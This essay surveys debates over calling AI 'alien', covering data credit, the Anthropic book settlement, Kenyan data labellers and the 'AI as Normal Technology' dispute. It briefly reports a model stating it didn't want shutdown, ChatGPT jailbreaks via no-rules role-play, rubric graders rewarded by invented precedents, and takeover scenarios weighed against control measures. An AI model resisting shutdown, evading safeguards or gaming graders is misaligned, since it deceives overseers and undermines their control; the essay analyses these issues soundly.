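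### Tracing the contributors

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, wants people to be paid for the work that goes into AI. He published "There Is No A.I." in the New Yorker in April 2023. In an interview with UnHerd that year, he said that treating AI as an "alien intelligence" leaves people unable to act: "If you have an alien entity, what regulation is good?" He prefers to call it a form of social collaboration, a giant mash-up of what people have made. He still believes that people could use AI to destroy themselves.

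Lanier proposes calculating whose work contributed most to a valuable output, then crediting and perhaps paying those people. He calls this data dignity. *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI* quotes his example of a request for an animated film of someone's children in an oil-painting world of talking cats. The calculation might identify certain oil painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers. The same method would help to explain odd behaviour. If a chatbot turned menacing, its makers could look for the soap opera or fan fiction it was imitating.

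Researchers can already do some of this. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how the probability of an answer would change if the training data had included one more copy of a passage. (The estimate is gᵀH⁻¹h, where g shows how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the log-probability of the answer, h shows the same for the passage, and H describes the curvature of the training error.) When a 52-billion-parameter model wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential passages included stories about survival and about machines with human emotions, which is more or less what Lanier would predict.

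The results are less encouraging for Lanier's payments. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over a great many passages. The writer Andersen, whom Gupta and colleagues quote, compares some AI text to a blood product, which pools the contributions of vast numbers of people, and some to an organ from a single donor. Lanier's scheme would work well for text that comes mainly from one source, but for an ordinary cover letter, each contributor's share would probably be smaller than the cost of calculating it.

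### What Anthropic paid for

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best evidence so far of what human writing is worth to a company that makes language models. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2024. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the June 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how Anthropic got its books. One co-founder downloaded a pirated collection of 196,640 books in early 2021 and at least five million copies from another pirate library that June. The company took two million more in 2022. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

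Anthropic's engineers looked through the collection, tried different selections and came to prefer "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Judge William Alsup noted that the company could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and electricity.

Alsup nevertheless ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because it was "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, but he did not allow the permanent library of pirated copies. Facing a trial over that library, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, the count given in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). That count is far below seven million partly because the pirate libraries held many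 duplicates and the settlement covers only books with a registered copyright. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

So the settlement pays for how Anthropic obtained the books, not for what they added to Claude. It gives nothing to an author whose novel the company only bought second-hand and scanned, however much the model learned from it. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors gave up only claims about past copying and can still sue over what Claude writes.

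Calling AI alien played no visible part in any of this. If any comparison helped Anthropic, it was one with humans, because Alsup likened the models to readers who hope to become writers, and nobody expects readers to pay an author again for having learned from a book. The company also hid its sources by more ordinary means. During the case it handed over a spreadsheet showing what had gone into its training data, then took it back. It is still hard to say which models used the pirated books, and Bender and Gebru wanted documentation to prevent this sort of confusion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic used the books to train Claude, while the Authors Guild relays the company's statement that no model it released commercially had trained on the two largest pirate collections. Both could be partly true, since Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of these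 collections, and some of those models may never have been released commercially.

### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, agree that language models learn from human writing but deny that this makes the models humanlike or easy to understand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow an AI rather than design it. The engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of numbers, but not how the resulting numbers produce its behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to knowing every letter of a baby's DNA without being able to tell what the child will think or want.

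Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system can learn to predict people without becoming like them, just as an actor can learn to play drunks without getting drunk. Yudkowsky had made a related point in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A chemist writing up an experiment only has to record what happened, but a program that predicts the next number in the write-up has to model some of the chemistry. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it, and the skill of the people who wrote the training data doesn't limit the model's skill. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that a sufficiently capable AI would have strange goals of its own and would kill everyone in pursuing them.

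The argument about growing is a good answer to anyone who thinks that naming the ingredients explains the result. Millière and Buckner make the same distinction between describing a model's task and explaining its mechanism. The comparison to an actor is less convincing, because an actor has a sober self underneath the role, and the people arguing about masks disagree about whether a language model has anything similar. The comparison shows that humanlike writing doesn't guarantee a humanlike mind, but it doesn't show that the mind is unlike ours. How far AI cognition resembles human cognition is still an open scientific question.

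Describing models as "grown" can also leave out much deliberate work. Anthropic's staff chose books by subject and quality, and compared the effects of using more or fewer. A farmer doesn't design a tomato's cells either, but he picks the seed and the field, and he is responsible for what he sells. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't dispute this. They want governments to stop AI companies from building more powerful systems, which would make little sense if they thought nobody was in charge.

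### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof from November 2026 is a hard test for both sides. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum doesn't converge. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every point where the function equals zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be, meaning that the count of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x log x. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the conjecture.

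On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main library, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

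A parrot couldn't have produced this proof by repeating its training data, because the data contained no proof. Memorisation used to be a serious worry. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems that weren't in its training data. The proof is also hard to reconcile with Farrell and colleagues' 2025 claim that large models tend to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their data or entirely new.

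The same article offers an answer. It suggested that models might find patterns across human knowledge that are "invisible to any particular human", and a proof that combines known number theory in a new way could be one of those. But human mathematicians also work by recombining what others have written. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as reorganising existing culture, it is hard to think of a discovery that wouldn't, so the description no longer distinguishes a cultural technology from a mathematician.

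The proof supports Yudkowsky's claim that a model can outdo the people it learned from, but it isn't evidence that Claude has strange goals. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

Whether the proof is alien depends partly on its length. Reading its 17 million lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. A 76,000-line version, which would take about 21 hours at the same speed, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) reports in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" that computer checks confirmed this version too. Specialists may be able to study it, as Go players studied AlphaGo's move 37.

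Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a library of established mathematics that hundreds of volunteers have written since 2017. The headline in Understanding AI credits only Alpöge, while Mowshowitz's puts Claude first. Neither headline calls Claude alien or mentions the volunteers.

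## Kenyan data workers and the labour behind a chatbot

On 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, TIME magazine published Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). Before then, few people had heard of the workers in Nairobi who helped make the chatbot fit for public use. Perrigo had read payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and had interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods.

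### What OpenAI bought from Sama

GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it had learned from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean its training data by hand, so OpenAI borrowed a method from social media companies. People read sample passages and label them with categories such as hate speech, violence or sexual abuse. Engineers then train a separate program on the labelled passages to estimate how likely a new passage is to belong to each category. If the estimate is high enough, the program blocks the passage. OpenAI built this program into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them. OpenAI said the labels also helped it remove toxic text from its training data.

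The labels came from Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, which markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. About three dozen workers read them, split into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

The workers and Sama disagree about the pace and the pay. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes for texts that could run to more than 1,000 words. Sama said the number was 70. Perrigo calculated that the workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama said they could earn $1.46 to $3.74 but wouldn't say which jobs paid the most. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama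 $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said the fee also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors.

One worker told Perrigo he had recurring visions of a scene he had read, and called the work "torture". All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said staff could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

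Two members of the project later spoke under their own names. Richard Mathenge led a team, and Mophat Okinyi checked its labels. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Okinyi said he was glad to see ChatGPT become famous, but "making it safe destroyed my family." He described insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and said his wife had left him.

Sama ended the contracts eight months early, and the exact reason is unclear. In February 2022 it had started collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. A billing document suggests that some of them showed child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it hadn't opened them. Sama told Perrigo it cancelled all its work for OpenAI because of the request for images. Workers remember managers blaming an article Perrigo had just published about Sama's Facebook moderators.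 A Sama spokesperson later said the firm wanted to focus on labelling images and video, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most of the workers moved to other projects without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit material, and some lost their jobs.

### Autonomous machines and "collaborators"

*The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru, appeared in Noema in October 2022, three months before Perrigo's article. It argued that the public was paying attention to the wrong things. Gebru had by then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Miceli studies data workers and Williams, a former Amazon driver, is a researcher.

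They argue that films such as *The Terminator* have taught people to expect machines with a will of their own, and that news outlets reinforce that expectation. One of the most discussed AI stories of 2022 was a Google engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient. While people worry about machines that don't exist, companies depend on millions of badly paid workers and face little pressure to treat them better. They therefore ask journalists and researchers to drop "narratives of fully autonomous machines with human-like agency" and write about the workers.

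Their best example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers released in 2009. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival at recognising its images, and the result brought deep learning into the mainstream. AlexNet needed the labels, though people usually tell this as a story about a clever network. The labels came from people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website with the motto "artificial artificial intelligence" that paid as little as a few cents per task.

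The example shows that people did work that the machine gets credit for, but Williams and colleagues offer no evidence that talk of sentient machines distracted anyone from the workers. Attention to the machine may not reduce attention to them. Perrigo's article was news largely because ChatGPT was, and excitement about ChatGPT probably brought the workers' story more readers than it would otherwise have had.

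In *The Fetish of Autonomy* (2025), the geographer Richard Kirk draws on Karl Marx to explain why the mistake is so easy to make. Marx argued that buyers treat a product's value as a property of the thing itself and forget the labour that went into it. Kirk thinks people do the same with a chatbot's intelligence. He adds that executives and founders encourage the illusion because they profit from it.

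In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), Advait Sarkar argues that the friendlier phrase in his title can also hide the people who make AI. By December 2022, more than 2,250 papers on Google Scholar used it. Sarkar points out that Adobe's programmers are paid and credited for Photoshop, and designers for what they make with it. AI adds a third group, the people who labelled the examples. He argues that if a designer says she "collaborated" with an AI, the machine gets the credit for the labellers' share. Sarkar concludes that human-AI collaboration is really "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised". He compares it to the automat, an American restaurant where customers took hot meals from coin-operated compartments and never saw the cooks.

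Sarkar would rather call AI a tool, but he also writes that the way AI replays human intelligence "is nothing like human intelligence", which is close to what many people mean by alien. He objects to treating a program as a colleague, and calling it alien doesn't do that. The Noema essay also objects to machines that seem autonomous or human-like. Neither text is about the word "alien", so critics who use them against it need a further argument.

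### Workers' own accounts

Miceli and others also run the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers in nine countries research their own workplaces and publish their findings as reports, films, podcasts or comics. In one comic, two workers in France describe posing as chatbots for Scale AI, one of the largest data companies. In the documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge (2024) interviews other former Sama workers and argues that "without us, there is no AI". The contributors are mostly people with grievances, and Gebru's institute is one of the funders, so the accounts are better evidence that such experiences can happen than that they are typical.

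Michael Geoffrey Asia trained for a career in air cargo but ended up labelling data at Sama, where the pay didn't cover his family's needs. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) describes his second job, writing intimate messages to strangers for five cents each. He played three to five invented people at a time and took over conversations that colleagues had begun. A secrecy agreement stopped him from telling his wife, who thought he was fixing servers.

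Asia came to suspect that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or that some customers thought they were already talking to one. The company never told him. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) calls him "the real human labor behind AI sex bots", which states as fact what he only suspected. Even if his suspicion is right, his employer hid him behind the persona of Jessica, a 24-year-old student from California, and calling AI alien had little to do with it.

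Data workers in Kenya have also organised. TIME reported that 150 workers, including Mathenge, voted in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. Former ChatGPT moderators petitioned for an investigation and for a law recognising harmful content as an occupational hazard. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements.

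In the best-known lawsuit, filed in 2022, former Facebook moderator Daniel Motaung accused Sama and Meta of forced labour, human trafficking and union busting, according to Condia. In this and later cases, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that didn't operate there. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. Meta's defence relied on geography and subcontracting, so a company in any industry could have used it.

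### Lawyers, checklists and automatic grading

The best-paid data work looks quite different in 2026, because AI laboratories now hire people who are good at the jobs they want models to do. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Mercor, a start-up that supplies many of these experts, advertises an average of $86 an hour and says it pays out about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). At that pace, it pays out $200,000, the full value of OpenAI's contracts with Sama, in about two and a half hours. Four fifths of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States.

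The change came from a problem with training. Automatic tests had made models good at programming, but no such test exists for a legal brief or an advertisement. Companies therefore pay experts to write one, called a rubric: a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Another AI system can then grade thousands of attempts against the list. (In a simple version the score is Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight the expert gave that criterion.)

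Josh Dzieza investigated this work for The Verge and New York Magazine. The Chinese site 凤凰网 translated his article as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), or "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". One of his subjects, who uses the name Katya, lost her content marketing work to AI. Mercor used an AI called Melvin to interview her and had her install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". She liked the work and the pay. After two days the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor soon announced that it was over.

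In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in Europe against Scale AI over how its Outlier platform monitors its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day and said that contributors agree to its practices. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that regulators haven't found any wrongdoing.

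Low-paid labelling continues, though companies have tightened some of their rules. Anthropic told AFP that it requires suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it has strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights.

Sarkar doubted in 2023 that AI companies could soon manage without these people. He argued that synthetic data (examples generated by a computer) only works where people have a good mathematical model of the subject, and that automatic feedback only works in narrow settings such as games. Both limits have turned out to be much looser than he thought. Language models now write training examples for other models, and automatic checks work for large parts of mathematics and programming. But he was partly right, because a person writing a rubric still has to decide what makes a legal brief good. That work now goes further, since one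 lawyer's checklist can help to grade thousands of answers, while a label from Sama described one passage. Kirk expects that AI may eventually do even the hidden work itself. The critics' point about labour would then apply only to past work, as it already does for the people who labelled ImageNet.

### Who hides the workers?

The evidence that companies keep data workers out of sight is strong, but most of it concerns contracts. OpenAI doesn't name the outsourcing firms it uses. After Perrigo's article on Facebook's moderators, a Lufthansa subsidiary wanted Sama to delete the evidence of their business relationship from Sama's website. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes how five members of the moderators' union asked companies for their own personal data to trace the network of firms behind their jobs. Companies could keep all this secret equally well if everyone called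 AI a tool, just as most people don't know who sewed their shirts even though nobody thinks shirts are alien.

Well-paid workers are a useful comparison. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors also work in secret, under "hefty non-disclosure agreements". But data companies boast about how many doctors and lawyers they have, while OpenAI never advertised its three dozen readers in Nairobi. If calling AI alien were what hid the workers, it ought to hide the lawyers too. A simpler explanation is that a customer is impressed to hear that a lawyer trained the model and disturbed to hear about Sama. (Sama itself wasn't shy. For years a giant sign outside its Nairobi office called it "the soul of AI".)

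The critics' claim is more plausible in a weaker form. Secrecy agreements keep workers from talking, and describing AI as alien may make customers less likely to ask about them. Someone who believes that a chatbot's good manners emerged from a mysterious machine may never wonder who read the worst of the internet to produce them. Sarkar, drawing on research by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, gives two motives companies have for encouraging this belief: the product seems magical to customers, and investors think it can grow without hiring. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the language and the secrecy agreements both help hide the workers. Confirming this would require showing that people who read about alien or autonomous machines think less about workers than people who read about tools.

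### What the labels didn't settle

Researchers who worry that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe can accept everything Perrigo found and still say that labelling doesn't make a model predictable. Each label gives the right answer for only one passage, so many versions of the detector could get all the labelled passages right and still disagree about the rest. Sometimes even the right answer is unclear. One Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a rape victim later seems to consent, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

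In ChatGPT's first weeks, users found that they could get round its safeguards by asking it to play a character who had no rules. The people who had labelled text and rated answers hadn't planned for that, and knowing all their names wouldn't have helped anyone foresee it. Grading rubrics can also have unplanned results. If a rubric rewards a legal brief for citing precedents and the grader doesn't look them up, a model can score well by inventing them.

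This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people must be in control of a system they made, but it doesn't address complaints about wages or credit, because Okinyi's work was worth the same whether or not ChatGPT was predictable. The two issues are also connected. OpenAI hired Sama because it couldn't rely on GPT-3's output. So when a company says its model is strange and hard to control, that is a reason to ask who it pays to check the output, and how much.

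## The essay "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies to it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to describing AI as alien mainly because of the policies that follow from it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, criticizes both utopian and dystopian accounts for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Anyone who sees AI this way will want to contain it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think containment would make the more likely harms of AI worse.

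Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson lists some things they regard as normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and the kind of safety chaos that American meatpacking once went through. The word confused enough readers that Narayanan and Kapoor began *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) by explaining that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

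### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI a normal technology. They describe current AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and that its economic effects will take decades to arrive. And they recommend that people treat AI as something they can and should control, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, if AI starts to slip out of human control, the prediction will have failed, but the advice to keep control will still be sensible, though harder to follow.

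All of this concerns society as a whole. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside whether an individual user is better off thinking of a chatbot as a tool or as something like an intern or a tutor. Mollick's advice to imagine "an alien person" could therefore help someone write better prompts even if it would be a poor basis for law.

The prediction depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Someone invents a method, such as the language model, companies build products with it, and people and organisations then have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the whole building around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

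Caution further slows the adoption of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the illness.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the ladder of species that people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often draw, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI climbing past them. The two doubt that intelligence fits on one scale, and they think we should measure power instead, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Human biology has barely changed since before people had technology, yet modern humans can alter the climate because they have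 better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people who have no tools.

The essay's central distinction is between a system's capability, which is what it is able to do, and its power, which depends on what it can access. A model that could make a bank transfer if given access to an account, but has no such access, has the capability without the power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. The worry is that more capable systems will gain more power and people will then lose control of them.

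That leaves two places to step in. In rough terms, the probability of a catastrophe is P(AI gains great power) × P(it acts against people, given that power). Risk-focused researchers tend to assume that the first number will end up high, so they work on the second through alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is too brittle to rely on and want to keep the first number low. (They wouldn't put a figure on either, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis.)

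Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Organisations usually test a system on minor tasks first. They can also borrow methods from other fields, such as circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI in ways like these to make up a growing share of human work.

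"AI as Normal Technology" expects market forces to drive most efforts to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Its best evidence is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the industry and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. But the essay acknowledges that market forces had the opposite effect in social media. The harm done by a feed is much harder to trace than a car crash, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals towards more algorithmic recommendations. Facebook's part in Myanmar belongs with this exception, because Meta controlled its software the whole time and still didn't protect the Rohingya.

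### From power to policy

If the danger is a mind that will outwit people, it makes sense to let as few organisations as possible build one. Governments would license developers, restrict chip exports and forbid companies to publish their models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons.

If the danger is mostly people who use AI for their own ends, the same measures look worse. They concentrate a powerful technology in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model then affects everyone who depends on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The model itself also can't do much to stop misuse. Whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud depends on what the sender does next, which is information the model doesn't have. So Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences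 where the email arrives, in spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. For bioweapons, they would guard the dangerous materials and equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. It includes duties to report incidents, protection for whistle-blowers and more technical expertise in government. Developers and the organisations that deploy AI carry the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. Most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a few involve trade-offs. Freely available models, for example, would weaken monopolies but could also make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

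"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a developer that trusts its chatbot to recognise bad intentions. The developer might give the chatbot access to users' search histories so that it can judge their intentions better. The chatbot then has more power because someone treated it as a mind with good judgement. On this argument, describing AI as a separate species can help to give it the power that people fear.

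### Normal, but not harmless

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, critics such as Bender want to talk about companies rather than creatures, but they argue for it differently. Bender denies that "AI" names a coherent technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each new method lets computers do more tasks with less programming, and they expect AI far more advanced than today's. Their argument would hold even if companies had paid every writer and data worker well. Like the ethics critics, they rank inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press above catastrophe, and they suggest taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell notes that their case against aggressive safety laws doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

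Some critics of AI dislike the label too. In a November 2026 talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, treated the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice. That seems fair, since the word can make the use of AI in schools sound settled, and not everyone wants it to be.

The label has also puzzled people who are more worried about AI's power. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, says that Narayanan seems to allow for a gradual path to systems that can replace humans in much of what they do. If so, its author thinks, "normal" is the wrong word. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) takes the intermediate position that AI is much more unknowable than electricity or the internet, which can be true of a company's product as well as of an alien species.

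### The AI Futures Project's reply

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group. Its scenario "AI 2027", also from April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly surpass humans. Scott Alexander, a doctor and well-known blogger, set out the group's objections in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues warn of "beings as capable as the brightest humans" that work many times faster and that anyone can copy. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of description.

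But much of the reply is about people. Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users determine how fast it is adopted. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Shortly before the group began writing, Elon Musk's social network X released a version of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". X took it down briefly, then brought it back, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the paperclip robot, whose owner shuts it down after one bad errand.

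In "AI 2027", the important users of AI are governments, armed forces and above all the AI companies themselves, which can put a new model to work on their own research the day it is ready. What hospitals and factories do hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it needs separate analysis. Alexander and his colleagues respond that the American military buys its AI from the same companies, so leaving out military AI removes one of the main reasons to expect a race.

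On intelligence, they borrow a joke from a paper that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and people disagree about how to measure it. A jumbo jet is still larger than a human, and nobody needs a precise scale to see that Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is badly defined, but it doesn't address the claim about power. The archbishop who employed Mozart had power over him despite being less clever.

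They also doubt that human ability is a natural ceiling, since every record-holder eventually loses the record to someone better. A commenter who mostly agreed with them noted that records in most fields improve by smaller and smaller amounts, and suggested that they explain instead why AI is different.

Alexander and his colleagues think that monitoring and restricted access will work only while AI is near the human level. They quote a computer scientist's joke that there are two kinds of security problem, depending on whether your enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password will stop an ordinary thief, but nothing will stop Mossad. Spy agencies therefore worry about the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers, and the group wants AI's goals to get the same attention. The comparison is questionable, though, because Mossad is formidable thanks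 to a state's money and agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose not to give AI anything like that.

The reply is more convincing against the essay's treatment of catastrophic misalignment, in which a very powerful AI acts against its makers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers measured its path better. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation won't remove the uncertainty. Alexander and his colleagues answer that forecasts of nuclear war also rest on judgement, and that skilled forecasters' estimates of its dangers have differed by a factor of ten. Their example of early March 2020, when some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unconfirmed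 assumptions, illustrates why being unsure whether a danger is real doesn't justify acting as though it isn't.

The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both sides want transparency, whistle-blower protections and incident reports. The group denies wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It would rather regulate those companies and have governments sign treaties, which it thinks would also reduce the concentration of power.

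### Chess and the human who uses AI

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, repeats some of these points with newer evidence. Its author also criticizes the claim that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than people who work with AI. The author argues that this claim is "true by construction" because every improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the team.

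After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov promoted contests in which a human and a computer played as a team, and argued for years that such teams were better than any computer alone. By around 2013 the human added nothing to the team's play. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they say matters in chess but not in most other work. The LessWrong essay counters with the prediction of protein structures, where human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90, and with mathematical proof. It also cites an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

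The essay is persuasive on capability, but capability doesn't guarantee power. A chess program can make its human partner useless and still control nothing beyond the board. The LessWrong author answers that intelligence has always gone with power, since powerful people hire clever ones, and that an AI will be able to hire people and other AIs. But an AI would need money and permission to hire anyone, and at first somebody would have to give it both.

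Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the LessWrong essay, both predictions are already failing. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that models had passed the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. These findings cast doubt on the prediction but had not yet refuted it. On persuasion, the essay cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won debates more often than humans did. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had specifically ruled out tests of that kind. The essay also mentions suicides linked to chatbots,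 which are far more serious but don't compare a chatbot with a trained human.

The essay warns that future AI "may have strange and alien motivations". However, the most concrete danger the author fears is that AI will help people engineer pathogens, which does not depend on the AI's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework already covers the danger of terrorists who use a good tool. The remaining dispute is whether screening orders for dangerous materials would be enough.

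### Who decides how much power AI has

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The "AI 2027" team expects AI to transform the world within a decade, perhaps with superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the sun, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself or be allowed to improve itself without supervision.

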